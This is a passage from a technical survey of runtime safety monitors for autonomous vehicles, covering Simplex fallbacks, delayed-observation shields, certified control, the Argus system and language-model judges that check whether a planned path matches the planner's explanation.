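The designer needs a second rule for handing control back to the planner. If the planner regained control as soon as the car became recoverable, the same bad plan could trigger another switch a moment later. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore keeps the fallback in control for a minimum dwell time so that the vehicle can stabilise first.

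Some designs correct the plan instead of replacing it. In every cycle, a safety filter searches for the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe. Jäger and colleagues point out that the filter can switch rapidly on and off near the edge of the safe region, which wears out brakes and steering. It is also hard to guarantee that the search will finish in time when the vehicle dynamics are complicated.

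### When the monitor itself is late

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the fallback controller both run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee, so the system can't treat a missing verdict as an acceptance.

Under the switching condition, each acceptance is valid for one more loop plus the monitor's latency, so the controller can treat it as a permit that expires after that time. If no new permit arrives by then, the fallback starts. The timer and the fallback have to run on hardware that keeps working when the monitor's computer fails.

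A designer can tolerate an occasional late verdict by adding another Δ to the margin. In the van example, each late verdict tolerated raises the threshold by 2 m. Tolerating two raises it to 49.6 m, just inside the 50 m detection range, and tolerating a third would push it past that range. Tolerating one or two would prevent many needless stops, but fewer if late verdicts come in bunches.

The type of switching rule affects how often the timer runs out. Jäger and colleagues distinguish rules that engineers work out in advance from proofs that the computer attempts during the drive to check whether the fallback could still recover. The rules take little time but can be overcautious, while the proofs let the planner keep control for longer but may overrun. One design the group reviews switches to a stored safe sequence of commands when the proof takes too long.

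### Shields and old observations

A shield checks each action and replaces forbidden ones with allowed ones. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* how to build one by modelling driving as a game between the car and its surroundings. In each turn the surroundings make a move, such as another car braking, and the car then accelerates, brakes or coasts. The designer marks some states as lost, such as those where two cars are in the same place. Before the drive, a program works out which actions in each state allow the car to avoid lost states forever, whatever the surroundings do. On the road, the shield looks up the allowed actions for the current state. If the planner's action is among them, the shield passes it on, and otherwise it picks one that is.

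This lookup fails when observations arrive late. With a delay of δ steps, the shield has only the state from δ steps ago and a list of the actions it has allowed since. From these it computes every state the car might be in now, and it allows an action only if the car could take it in any of those states and still stay safe afterwards. In one test, a pedestrian can move 1 m per half-second step. After a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the observed position in any direction, so the shield has to brake earlier.

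When several replacement actions are safe, the shield picks the one with the best average score over all the states the car might be in. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two scores. Robustness is the number of steps from a state to the nearest unsafe one, and controllability is the longest observation delay under which the state remains safe. The two scores led to almost the same number of interventions, and robustness takes less computation.

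The researchers tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. The shields prevented every collision in the junction tests, where another car could brake or accelerate at will. With longer delays, they braked earlier and sometimes switched on and off several times in one approach, because they were designed for worst cases that did not happen. Computing the shield for the pedestrian scene took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. This computation is done before the drive, so it does not add to the car's reaction time.

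The number of states is a more serious limit. The junction model allows 51 distances and 21 speeds for each of two cars, which gives 1.15 million combinations. A third car modelled the same way would raise that to 1.2 billion. These shields are therefore practical for a simple junction or crossing but not for a busy street.

### Distance rules, predictions and imitation

Most fast monitors use a check that takes less computation than solving a complete game. A fixed distance rule needs only a few arithmetic operations for each nearby vehicle. It can reject a harmless plan because it allows for the worst thing the other driver could do.

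A prediction check estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds and compares those positions with the plan. A cautious version computes a reachable tube, which is every position another vehicle could reach within a given time, and rejects any plan that enters it. This version rejects many safe plans, because the planner's car and the other vehicle may pass through the same place at different times.

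Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a small network called SPARQ to imitate a slower check. When the planner's perception misses a vehicle and a separate perception monitor detects the failure, SPARQ determines whether the missed vehicle makes the current plan dangerous. For example, a car in the middle of the planned path matters, while one parked far from the path does not.

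SPARQ was trained on plans made without knowledge of one vehicle. The vehicle was removed from a recorded traffic scene before the planner ran, or sometimes added to the scene used for scoring. A rule-based program then scored each plan with the vehicle present. The rules rank avoiding a collision above staying on the road, and both above obeying traffic lights and speed limits. SPARQ learned to predict whether a plan's score would fall in the safe, risky or critical range. It can rate about 256 plans in 24 ms, and it needs another 6 ms to propose an alternative if the planner's choice is unsafe.

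The table shows how well each method identified critical plans in recordings from Las Vegas. In the two-player game, both vehicles steer towards a collision if they can.

| Method | Critical plans detected | Plans flagged as critical that were critical | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% | 42 |
| Reachable tube, constant speed | 92% | 35% | 100 |
| Reachable tube, changing speed | 99% | 30% | 100 |
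| Two-player game | 94% | 23% | 100 |

The most cautious tube missed 1% of critical plans, but seven in ten of its warnings were wrong. SPARQ missed 8%, and about three in ten of its warnings were wrong. The comparison favours SPARQ somewhat, because the program that produced the correct answers used the same simple model of vehicle motion as SPARQ's training data, whereas the tubes used a different one. SPARQ was also given the exact state of the missing vehicle, which a real perception monitor could only estimate.

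The speed gain was modest. Imitation roughly halved the time for the task, from about 50 ms with the original rule-based pipeline. The gain could be much larger with a slower teacher, but the network would still learn the teacher's mistakes and make new ones.

### Making the planner supply the proof

Finding evidence that a plan is safe can take far more work than checking that evidence. Chow and colleagues use this difference in an architecture called certified control. The planner sends each proposed action with a certificate, which contains the sensor readings that support the action. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the planner can select readings but can't alter them. The monitor checks only whether the selected readings are sufficient evidence that the action is safe.

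For driving straight ahead, the certificate contains lidar points. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser beam between the car and the point of reflection. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, cover the width and height of the lane, and leave no large gaps between them. One setting rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, or wider than 90 cm at 96 m. At the longer distance, it would detect a car but not a motorcycle. The check takes tens of milliseconds, and a finer one would take longer.

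The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. The controller filtered out the confetti and submitted the remaining points, and the monitor accepted them. They then used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and made the filter discard these real obstacles too. The discarded points left gaps, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepares the certificate.

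Evidence from cameras is weaker. A second certificate contains an image and the planner's estimate of the lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. This check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Chow and colleagues consider too slow for a production car. It also failed when the paint was faded or other cars hid the lines. A bright reflection on a concrete barrier might pass as a lane line, so the researchers added lidar points to show that the line lies on the ground. In the test, the monitor rejected a false line on a raised platform, but it relied on the controller's estimate of where the ground was, which came without proof.

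### Argus

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part system that combines a monitor and a fallback for driving models that turn camera images directly into plans.

- The takeover gate receives every plan and either passes it on or activates the fallback. It makes this choice by reading short lists of recent hazard warnings.
- The hazard monitor fills those lists. It runs in parallel with the driving model, builds an overhead map from the cameras and predicts the movements of the car and other road users over the next three seconds. It warns of collisions, failures to stop at signs or red lights, and stalling in the road.
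- The hazard mitigator is the fallback. It plans a path around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a standard car-following formula. The formula treats each obstacle, stop line or road user on a collision course as a vehicle ahead, and the mitigator uses the lowest speed that results.

Wang and colleagues set the gate to take over when four of the last five checks warn of the same collision or stop-signal hazard, and to return control after 20 clear checks in a row. To allow for prediction errors, the hazard monitor gradually enlarges the predicted outline of each vehicle, up to twice its original size for other vehicles.

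Argus was tested in CARLA with three driving models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, on the 220 short routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each violation. The table gives the results without and with Argus.

| Driving model | Driving score | Routes completed without a violation | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
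| TCP | 39.3 → 60.2 | 14.6% → 32.7% | 8.2 → 4.3 |
| UniAD | 44.6 → 68.6 | 14.1% → 39.6% | 10.7 → 4.9 |
| VAD | 43.3 → 67.0 | 17.3% → 39.1% | 10.7 → 5.2 |

The average gain in driving score here is 54%. Wang and colleagues report an overall gain of 150%, which averages this figure with a gain of 247% on a second benchmark of 20 long routes. The 54% is more useful because scores on the long routes rose only from between 0.4 and 0.8 to between 1.6 and 2.1 out of 100, and no car completed one without a violation. Argus reduced violations by an average of 64% across both benchmarks and all three types of hazard, but a car that has four or five collisions per kilometre is still far from safe.

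Perception errors explain only some of the remaining collisions. When Argus used the simulator's exact positions instead of camera estimates, stop-signal violations disappeared, but the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre. The fallback may be partly responsible. Its car-following formula has a braking setting of 20 m/s², nearly three times the hard braking in the van example, so the formula would need retuning for a real car.

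Argus as a whole is also much slower than its gate alone. The gate takes 0.003 ms and the mitigator about 12 ms, but the hazard monitor takes 365 ms when it works from camera images. With exact positions from the simulator it takes under 4 ms, so nearly all of the time goes into building the overhead map. Wang and colleagues note that 365 ms is still less than the 535 ms that UniAD needs per plan. But if UniAD ran in real time at that speed, the fourth plan would come 1.6 seconds after the first, and the verdict on it almost 2 seconds after the first. At 20 m/s the car would travel 39 m in that time. The simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, so it presumably pauses while the model computes. If so, the scores leave out most of this delay.

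The safety guarantee in *ARGUS* has the same gap. It assumes accurate perception and relies on the gate switching within one frame, but leaves out the time needed to detect the hazard and collect four warnings.

Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes in the three seconds before a violation. By that measure, Argus caught 94% of violations, and 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. A takeover a tenth of a second before a crash also counts as a success, which may be one reason collisions fell by only half.

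Acting on a single warning made Argus faster but less accurate. In a trial with UniAD on ten routes, this caught every violation, but 70% of takeovers were unnecessary and the driving score was 78.5. Requiring four warnings out of five still caught every violation, reduced unnecessary takeovers to 33% and raised the score to 83.6. With five out of five required, Argus missed a third of violations and the score fell to 68.7.

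### Acting between cycles and checking the mission

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, June 2026) extends fast monitoring by adding an enforcer that can suppress, delay or insert commands. The enforcer uses a hybrid automaton, a model that combines driving modes, such as cruising and braking, with equations for how speed and distance change within each mode.

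In one example, a faulty cruise control issues one command a second to a car that must stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. The car starts 95 m behind, at 10 m/s, while the one in front travels at a constant 13.9 m/s. After one second the controller orders the car to accelerate, but the rules allow that only beyond 100 m, so the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 seconds. When the gap later shrinks to 100 m, at 5.22 seconds, the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another order to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds. Without the enforcer, the gap would have fallen below 10 m.

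Inserting a command at 10.67 seconds avoids waiting for the next cycle at 11 seconds. This removes much of the Δ term in the switching condition, which matters most when the control loop is slow. But the enforcer receives no new observations between cycles. If the car in front braked just after a cycle began, the enforcer would keep using the old prediction until the next cycle.

The enforcer took an average of 4.67 ms to respond to each command in this example. The method works only if the model is simple enough for a computer to calculate its reachable states. The rules must also leave at least one safe action in every safe state, much as Simplex requires a fallback that still works.

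*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) addresses commands that are safe in traffic but make the trip fail, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or taking a detour that uses too much fuel. The paper's monitor simulates the next few steps of each command and rejects the command if the car would break a safety limit or could no longer complete its mission.

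Each method ran 108 times in a simple highway simulator with faulty mission commands. The planner succeeded in 44% of runs without a monitor. Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and success stayed between 40% and 48%. The mission monitor raised success to 73%, and its check took 0.08 ms per step.

Predicting more steps ahead helped, up to about four steps. When the monitor predicted one or two steps, the success rate was just over 50%, and the fallback activated about 16 times per run. With four steps, the success rate reached 72% and the fallback activated about five times per run. Longer predictions added almost nothing. The four-step monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without faults.

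The fallback had activated in all 30 runs that still failed. Detection was late or absent in only nine of them. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which did not help much in dense traffic or when the car had to reach a checkpoint on the other side of the road. Better detection alone would therefore have prevented few of these failures.

### Acting early and missing what the rules leave out

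The main argument for a fast veto is that only it can act before an unsafe plan takes effect. For comparison, Tsai and Hariri tested a monitor that applied the mission rules only to the car's current state. Its detection rate was 41%, but the success rate was 44%, the same as with no monitor. By the time it intervened, the car had often lost its chance to complete the mission.

But early action helps only if the monitor is right. In the Argus trial, a single warning led to a needless takeover more often than not, and waiting for more warnings improved the driving score. Frequent replanning already limits the harm from a single bad plan, so an immediate veto may help little and still risk a rear-end collision. The case for acting at once is strongest near the intervention deadline.

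Critics can also object that a fast monitor detects only the dangers its rules describe. The driving-safety monitors in Tsai and Hariri's tests worked as designed and still missed every mission fault. Argus covers three kinds of hazard, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would need extra rules to detect an illegal U-turn. Even a good physical check can lack context. Chow and colleagues note that their lidar monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

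Computing time need not stop developers from adding more rules, since the whole mission check took less than a tenth of a millisecond, but they have to think of each rule in advance. Certified control reduces this problem by requiring evidence that the road is clear. The monitor doesn't need a rule for fallen branches, because it rejects the plan if any object leaves a large enough gap in the lidar points. However, it also raises more false alarms when evidence is missing, as with the faded lane lines.

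Neither remedy helps much when the danger depends on what something means, as with a police officer's hand signals.

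## Using a slower model that reasons about a plan

A flooded road or a school bus with its stop sign out also changes what a car should do, regardless of the distances involved. A slow monitor built on a vision-language model can account for what these situations mean.

### What a distance rule cannot judge

A driver knows not to cross a charged fire hose lying across the lane, but a distance rule treats it only as an object a few centimetres high, if the sensors detect it at all. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues built a monitor for such scenes in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026). A vision-language model first receives 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's decisive response, and picks the action that the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this choice with what the car did. Hiding the car's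 response makes the model less likely to treat it as correct by default.

The test used 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed a wrong response. When the same model gave a single verdict from the video, it missed 51 of the 110 and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 normal clips. The two-step monitor missed only 25 but wrongly flagged 15. A variant with a hand-marked cut-off caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for brake lights on a video billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. At that speed, the method is suited to reviewing driving logs. To veto a plan, it would have to be much faster and compare the expected action with the planned path.

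Traffic rules combine facts that need interpretation, such as who has priority, with quantities that a program can calculate. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) uses a vision-language model to extract the facts from the scene and a logic program to apply selected rules of the UK Highway Code to the predicted result of each action. The verdicts are used to train a driving model, so they don't have to arrive in time to stop a car. A monitor could divide the work the same way if the vision-language model extracted the facts quickly enough.

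Some planners also output a description of the manoeuvre they plan. If Alpamayo 1.5 outputs "change lanes to the left" but its path turns left into the kerb, a monitor can detect the mismatch without a rule about kerbs.

### Whether the explanation is a fair standard

Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested this third kind of check in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026). They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and collected 150 pairs of a short explanation and a 6.4-second path. They chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often each problem occurs on ordinary roads.

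An explanation is a useful standard only if it is sound. The researchers counted one as reliable if the camera images supported its claims, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the reason given justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 explanations, 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained a claim the images didn't support, such as placing a "lead vehicle" ahead when it was in the next lane. For routine lane keeping, 61 of 75 passed. The pass rate was much lower when the model had to work out the lane layout or find a gap, at 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

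The researchers tested their monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable explanations and excluded 50 with unreliable ones. In 26 of the 100, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The excluded pairs included 8 of the full set's 17 unsafe plans, and a car on the road would have nobody to remove unreliable explanations first.

Researchers also disagree about whether the explanation influences the path at all. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration in the same scene. The path hardly changed as long as the model had camera images or its own recent motion to work from. *VLADriveBench*, another 2026 study that Yu and colleagues cite, concluded that the model's reasoning does shape its actions.

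If *CausalDriveBench* is right, a mismatch means only that two outputs of the same network disagree, which may still be a useful warning. Even if the paper is wrong, agreement would be weak evidence of safety, because both outputs depend on the same view of the scene and can share its mistakes.

### Comparing a sentence with a path

A sentence such as "nudge left" refers to a lane, while a path is a list of positions, so Yu and colleagues built three monitors to relate the two.

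The rule-based monitor uses a list of 200 phrases to convert the explanation into labels such as "turn left" or "slow down". It assigns similar labels to the path by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature. If at least one stated action is missing from the path, or the actions are in the wrong order, the monitor flags a mismatch.

The other two monitors give the explanation and the path to a judge, a model that scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a mismatch. The simpler monitor gives the judge positions and speeds relative to the car's starting point and heading. The lane-aware monitor adds the car's distance from the centre of the lane it is following, taken from a detailed map.

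One example shows why a monitor should judge a path relative to the lane. The explanation was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading. The path looked wrong only because the road bent right. Relative to the lane centre, the car moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, which matched the explanation. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the simpler monitor flagged this plan and the lane-aware one correctly accepted it.

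### Precision, recall and F1

With Opus 5.5 as its judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 25 plans, 21 of them correctly, and missed 5 of the 26 mismatches. Its precision, the share of flagged plans that had a mismatch, was 21/25, or 0.84. Its recall, the share of mismatches that it flagged, was 21/26, or 0.81.

F1 combines the two in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

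This average stays low if either value is low. For Opus 5.5 it is 0.82. F1 has no natural zero point, so a trivial monitor is a useful baseline. One that flagged all 100 plans would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.41.

The table gives the results for detecting mismatches. Precision, recall and time are for the lane-aware monitor, except in the last row. Each judge ran three times, and the accuracy figures come from the run with the middle F1.

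| Judge | F1 without lane position | F1 with lane position | Precision | Recall | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | not timed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.10 s |
| None (rule-based) | 0.38 | – | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2.1 ms |

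The first three judges are language models that write text before they answer. Jev is a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The rule-based monitor was by far the fastest, but its F1 was slightly lower than the F1 from flagging everything.

### Slower was not always better

Qwen3.5-4B took eight times as long as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and was less accurate. It is a small model, but it wrote about 4,760 tokens per verdict, compared with 690 for DeepSeek. Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, wrote only about 390, but its speed is unknown because its batch service doesn't report the time per query. Qwen ran on a single graphics processor in the laboratory, while DeepSeek and Jev ran on their providers' servers, so the times reflect the set-ups as much as the models.

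Every judge did better when given the lane position. Jev then scored 0.65 in a tenth of a second, only 9 ms longer than it took before. No judge scored above 0.62 without the lane position, even though DeepSeek took 2.91 seconds and Qwen took 27.2. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong flags, which fell from 15 to 4 for Opus 5.5 and from 28 to 22 for Jev. The lane-aware version also used different scoring instructions and worked examples, so the lane position may not account for the whole gain.

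Some errors remained because the judges took the explanation too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres a second. Other errors came from missing evidence. When the explanation was to keep a distance from the car ahead, the monitor received no measurement of that distance, so Qwen and DeepSeek sometimes treated mild acceleration as closing the gap.

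In the stalled-van example, the monitor had 0.32 seconds. Jev fits within that limit, with a 95th-percentile time of 0.16 seconds. DeepSeek is too slow. The car would travel 75 m during DeepSeek's median time and nearly 250 m during its 95th-percentile time of 12.3 seconds. These times exclude preparing the evidence, such as finding the lane on the map. Jev's time includes a network delay, which may not be short for a moving car.

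### Requiring two flags in a row

Yu and colleagues also tested whether repeated flags are more trustworthy. For 92 of the 100 pairs, they had usable data for the four preceding plans, spaced a tenth of a second apart. They ran the lane-aware monitor on all five plans, with Qwen as the judge, and compared each rule's alarm with the human label for the newest plan.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
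|---|---|---|---|
| Newest plan flagged | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Two flags in a row | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Three flags in a row | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Two of the last three | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Three of the last five | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The F1 score doesn't reflect how much waiting for a second flag changed the results. Counts calculated from the percentages show that wrong alarms fell from 16 to 2, while correct ones fell from 22 to 15 out of 25. Waiting for a third flag lost four more correct alarms and still left two wrong ones.

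The voting rules were worse than a single flag on both measures. One likely reason is that a vote can trigger an alarm about earlier plans after the planner has corrected its mistake. A rule that weighted recent verdicts more heavily also did worse than a single flag.

A designer can also raise precision by flagging only plans with the lowest score, 1. On all 100 pairs, Qwen then had a precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.42. Requiring a second flag kept more of the correct alarms at about the same precision. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold when an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and a loose one when it only marks a plan for later review.

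Waiting for the second plan takes 0.1 seconds, but each Qwen verdict would arrive half a minute late, even if many copies ran in parallel. Jev is fast enough to make this rule practical, but the published test covers only Qwen.

### Unsafe plans and false alarms

A mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car that announces a lane change and then stays in its lane may be safe. But among the 100 reliable pairs, 7 of the 26 mismatched plans were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones.

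With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans. It also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe plans with Opus 5.5, 21 with DeepSeek, 32 with Qwen and 38 with Jev. A better judge could not reduce false alarms much below 18, because a perfect mismatch detector would still flag 19 safe plans. It would also miss the same two unsafe plans that the monitor missed, because those plans matched their explanations.

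Two kinds of monitor that ignore the explanation did worse. One checks whether another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe plans and 33 of the safe ones. The other looks for unusual camera images, and its better version flagged 3 unsafe plans and 16 safe ones. Both are simple baselines, and the simulator doesn't supply all the information a system such as Argus needs, so the study can't show whether checking explanations is better than a strong hazard monitor.

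Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise estimate, since a 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 9 runs from about 40% to 97%. The researchers therefore collected 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of them, depending on the judge, and the version without lane position did about as well, with 7 to 9. The labels were also less certain here, as a second annotator agreed with the first on whether the explanation was reliable in only 13 of 19 candidate cases.

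All the plans were recordings, and no alarm made the simulated car brake, so the study doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes or cause new ones. Jev flagged 42% of the safe plans in this deliberately varied set. At ten plans a second, even a far lower false-alarm rate would be too high for automatic braking.

### Making the judges faster

Most of a language model's delay comes from writing its answer, because each token requires another pass through the network. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues limited a 7-billion-parameter driving monitor to a one-word answer, and also used faster attention code and compressed weights. They report that these changes together reduced its time from about 25 seconds to 0.5 seconds. Compression probably contributed little, since a version with ordinary 16-bit weights took 0.485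 seconds in their video test.

That version detected 77% of hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases. A 4-bit format called NF4 saved another 0.05 seconds but reduced the share of hazards detected to 10.6%. Overall accuracy still rose from 60% to 69%, because most cases were normal and the compressed model seldom flagged anything. NF4 had worked well on still images, so developers need to repeat the accuracy test on the monitor's own task after each change made for speed.

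A monitor that watches video can also avoid processing the same image twice. In their work on Alpamayo 1.5, Li and colleagues process only the newest frame and reuse stored results for the older ones, which makes the image-processing stages more than three times as fast. The stored results are slightly out of date, and the paths became less accurate until the researchers retrained the part of the model that produces the paths. Their method of drafting several words at once works well for Alpamayo because its explanations are short and follow a template. It may help a judge less, since a judge may write hundreds or thousands of tokens of free-form reasoning.

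Decision models don't write any text. As Weng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Our Own Jev* (2026), the model processes the evidence, the question and the permitted answers in a single pass, and the program reads off a probability for each answer. The researchers also trained open models of this kind, which a developer could in principle run inside the car instead of over a network. The largest scored 79.3% on 111 hard text questions, against 73.0% for the commercial Jev, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers could see those questions during development, and the results don't measure how well the models judge driving plans.

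An ordinary language model can also answer in one pass if the program reads the probabilities for its first token. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a problem with this shortcut when models compared two pieces of text. On 12% to 49% of pairs in one benchmark, three Qwen3 models would not have begun with a verdict. When the program forced one, the models picked the same position in both orders about 90% of the time, almost always the first. A developer can check how often this happens and let the model write only in those cases. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the writing. Accuracy changed little in most conditions, partly because the models were close to guessing on the difficult pairs either way.

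A fast judge can also pass its uncertain cases to a slower one. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and otherwise used GPT-6. On text comparisons, the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and had a median time of 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6. The median doesn't reflect the longer wait in the 31% of cases that went to GPT-6, and on two new sets of questions that share was 74%. In a car, the cases sent to the slower model would often be the scenes where the verdict matters most, and the car would need a safe manoeuvre ready while it waited.

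Jev came close to GPT-6 when the answer was clear from the text, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic. In the driving study, supplying the lane position raised Jev's F1 by only 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.21 for the other judges. Jev might have been expected to gain the most, because a judge given the lane position has less geometry to work out.

Another approach is to do the reasoning during training. *CritiqueDriveVLM* (2026) trains a fast driving model to reproduce the decisions of a slower one that reasons in words, so the fast model can drive without writing out any reasoning. A developer could train a judge the same way, much as SPARQ learned to imitate a slower rule-based check.

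The fastest method uses calculations that the planner has already made. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that uses the internal activations of a model controlling robot arms to estimate how much of the task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. The monitor takes 0.026 ms, compared with 550 ms for a separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. In simulation, the two separated failed runs from successful ones about equally well once the vision-language model had trained on the same tasks.

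The probe ran quickly but often detected failures late. With the threshold set to flag 5% of successful runs, it had caught 19% of failures halfway through a run and 64% by the end. It also depends on a task having a usual duration. A car waiting in a queue would fall behind schedule without doing anything wrong, so a driving version would have to estimate something other than progress.

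## Deciding how many plans to review before judging

Two kinds of fault are reasons to review several plans before acting. The first kind can't be found in a single plan, because each plan looks acceptable by itself. The second kind does show in a single plan, but the monitor makes so many errors that one verdict is weak evidence.

### Faults that no single plan shows

Even if a vehicle can safely pass a pillar ahead on either the left or the right, a planner that keeps switching between the two may drive into it. *SanD-Planner* (2026) reports such collisions, mostly near symmetrical obstacles, with a navigation planner that picked the best of many candidate paths at each step without knowing its previous choice.

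Some methods reduce this wavering in the planner itself. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) matches each candidate path against past ones, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) keeps the shape of the chosen path and recomputes only the speed along it. But a planner with a memory can also keep following a bad path.

A monitor can detect wavering by comparing successive plans where they overlap. Two 10-second plans issued a tenth of a second apart share 9.9 seconds. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, did this for robot arms. They averaged the distance between the two plans over the shared stretch and divided it by the range of movement, because the same disagreement matters more in a slow, precise motion. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so they smoothed the result:

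s_new = 0.9 s_old + 0.1 d

Here d is the latest disagreement and s is the score that triggers the alarm. If s starts at zero, one change of plan raises it to 10% of d. If the plan changes by d at every step, s passes 50% of d after seven plans, or 0.7 seconds at ten plans a second. The whole detector, which also checks for unusual activations inside the model, added only 1 to 3 ms to each planning step.

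A change of plan is not always a fault. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), predictions about other road users sometimes jumped from one behaviour to another. These jumps made one planner replan often and drive jerkily. Another planner, which prepared for several possible futures, seemed less sensitive to them.

Stalled progress is the opposite problem. If a car treats a parked lorry as part of a queue and waits behind it, the planner produces the same sensible plan ten times a second. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops. *Physical AI* (2026) describes Sentinel, a robot monitor that combines two detectors to address this. A quick statistical check looks for erratic plans, and a vision-language model looks for consistent actions that fail to achieve the goal.

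A simpler progress monitor counts the checks since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitors can look better than they are. All the failures in its simulations ran until the time limit, so a long run was almost certain to be a failure. Over whole runs, the monitor gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 98% of the time. This fell to 64% when only the early part of each run was counted, compared with 50% for guessing.

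Measurement error can hide slow drift. If a planner makes ten plans a second and each takes the car one centimetre further from the lane centre than the last, the car is a metre off after ten seconds, although no single step stands out. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example in which the average of noisy readings shifts by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The shift is invisible in a plot, and a statistical test needed about 500 readings to detect it, which would take 50 seconds at ten readings a second.

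### An amber light

Some traffic rules depend on the order or duration of events. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) built a monitor for the moment when a light turns amber and the car must either stop or drive on. They wrote its rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the rules below, d is the distance to the stop line, X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and X_0 is the greatest distance from which it can clear the junction before the amber phase ends.

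- If the light is red or amber and d has shrunk to X_C, the car must begin gentle braking.
- If the light has just changed from green to amber and d is between X_0 and X_C, the car must begin emergency braking.
- If the light has just changed from green to amber and d is at most X_0, the car must drive on.

In the notation, the emergency-braking rule is

G( green(t−1) ∧ amber(t) ∧ X_0 < d < X_C → X EmergencyBraking )

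G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula needs a sequence because it includes green(t−1), the colour one step earlier.

At 70 km/h, with 0.75 seconds of delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 78 m to stop. If the amber phase lasts three seconds and the car must travel 15 m past the stop line to clear the junction, it can get through in time only from within 43 m of the line (X_0). Between 43 and 78 m, it can neither stop gently nor get through in time. Emergency braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in 42 m, which is short enough anywhere in that zone.

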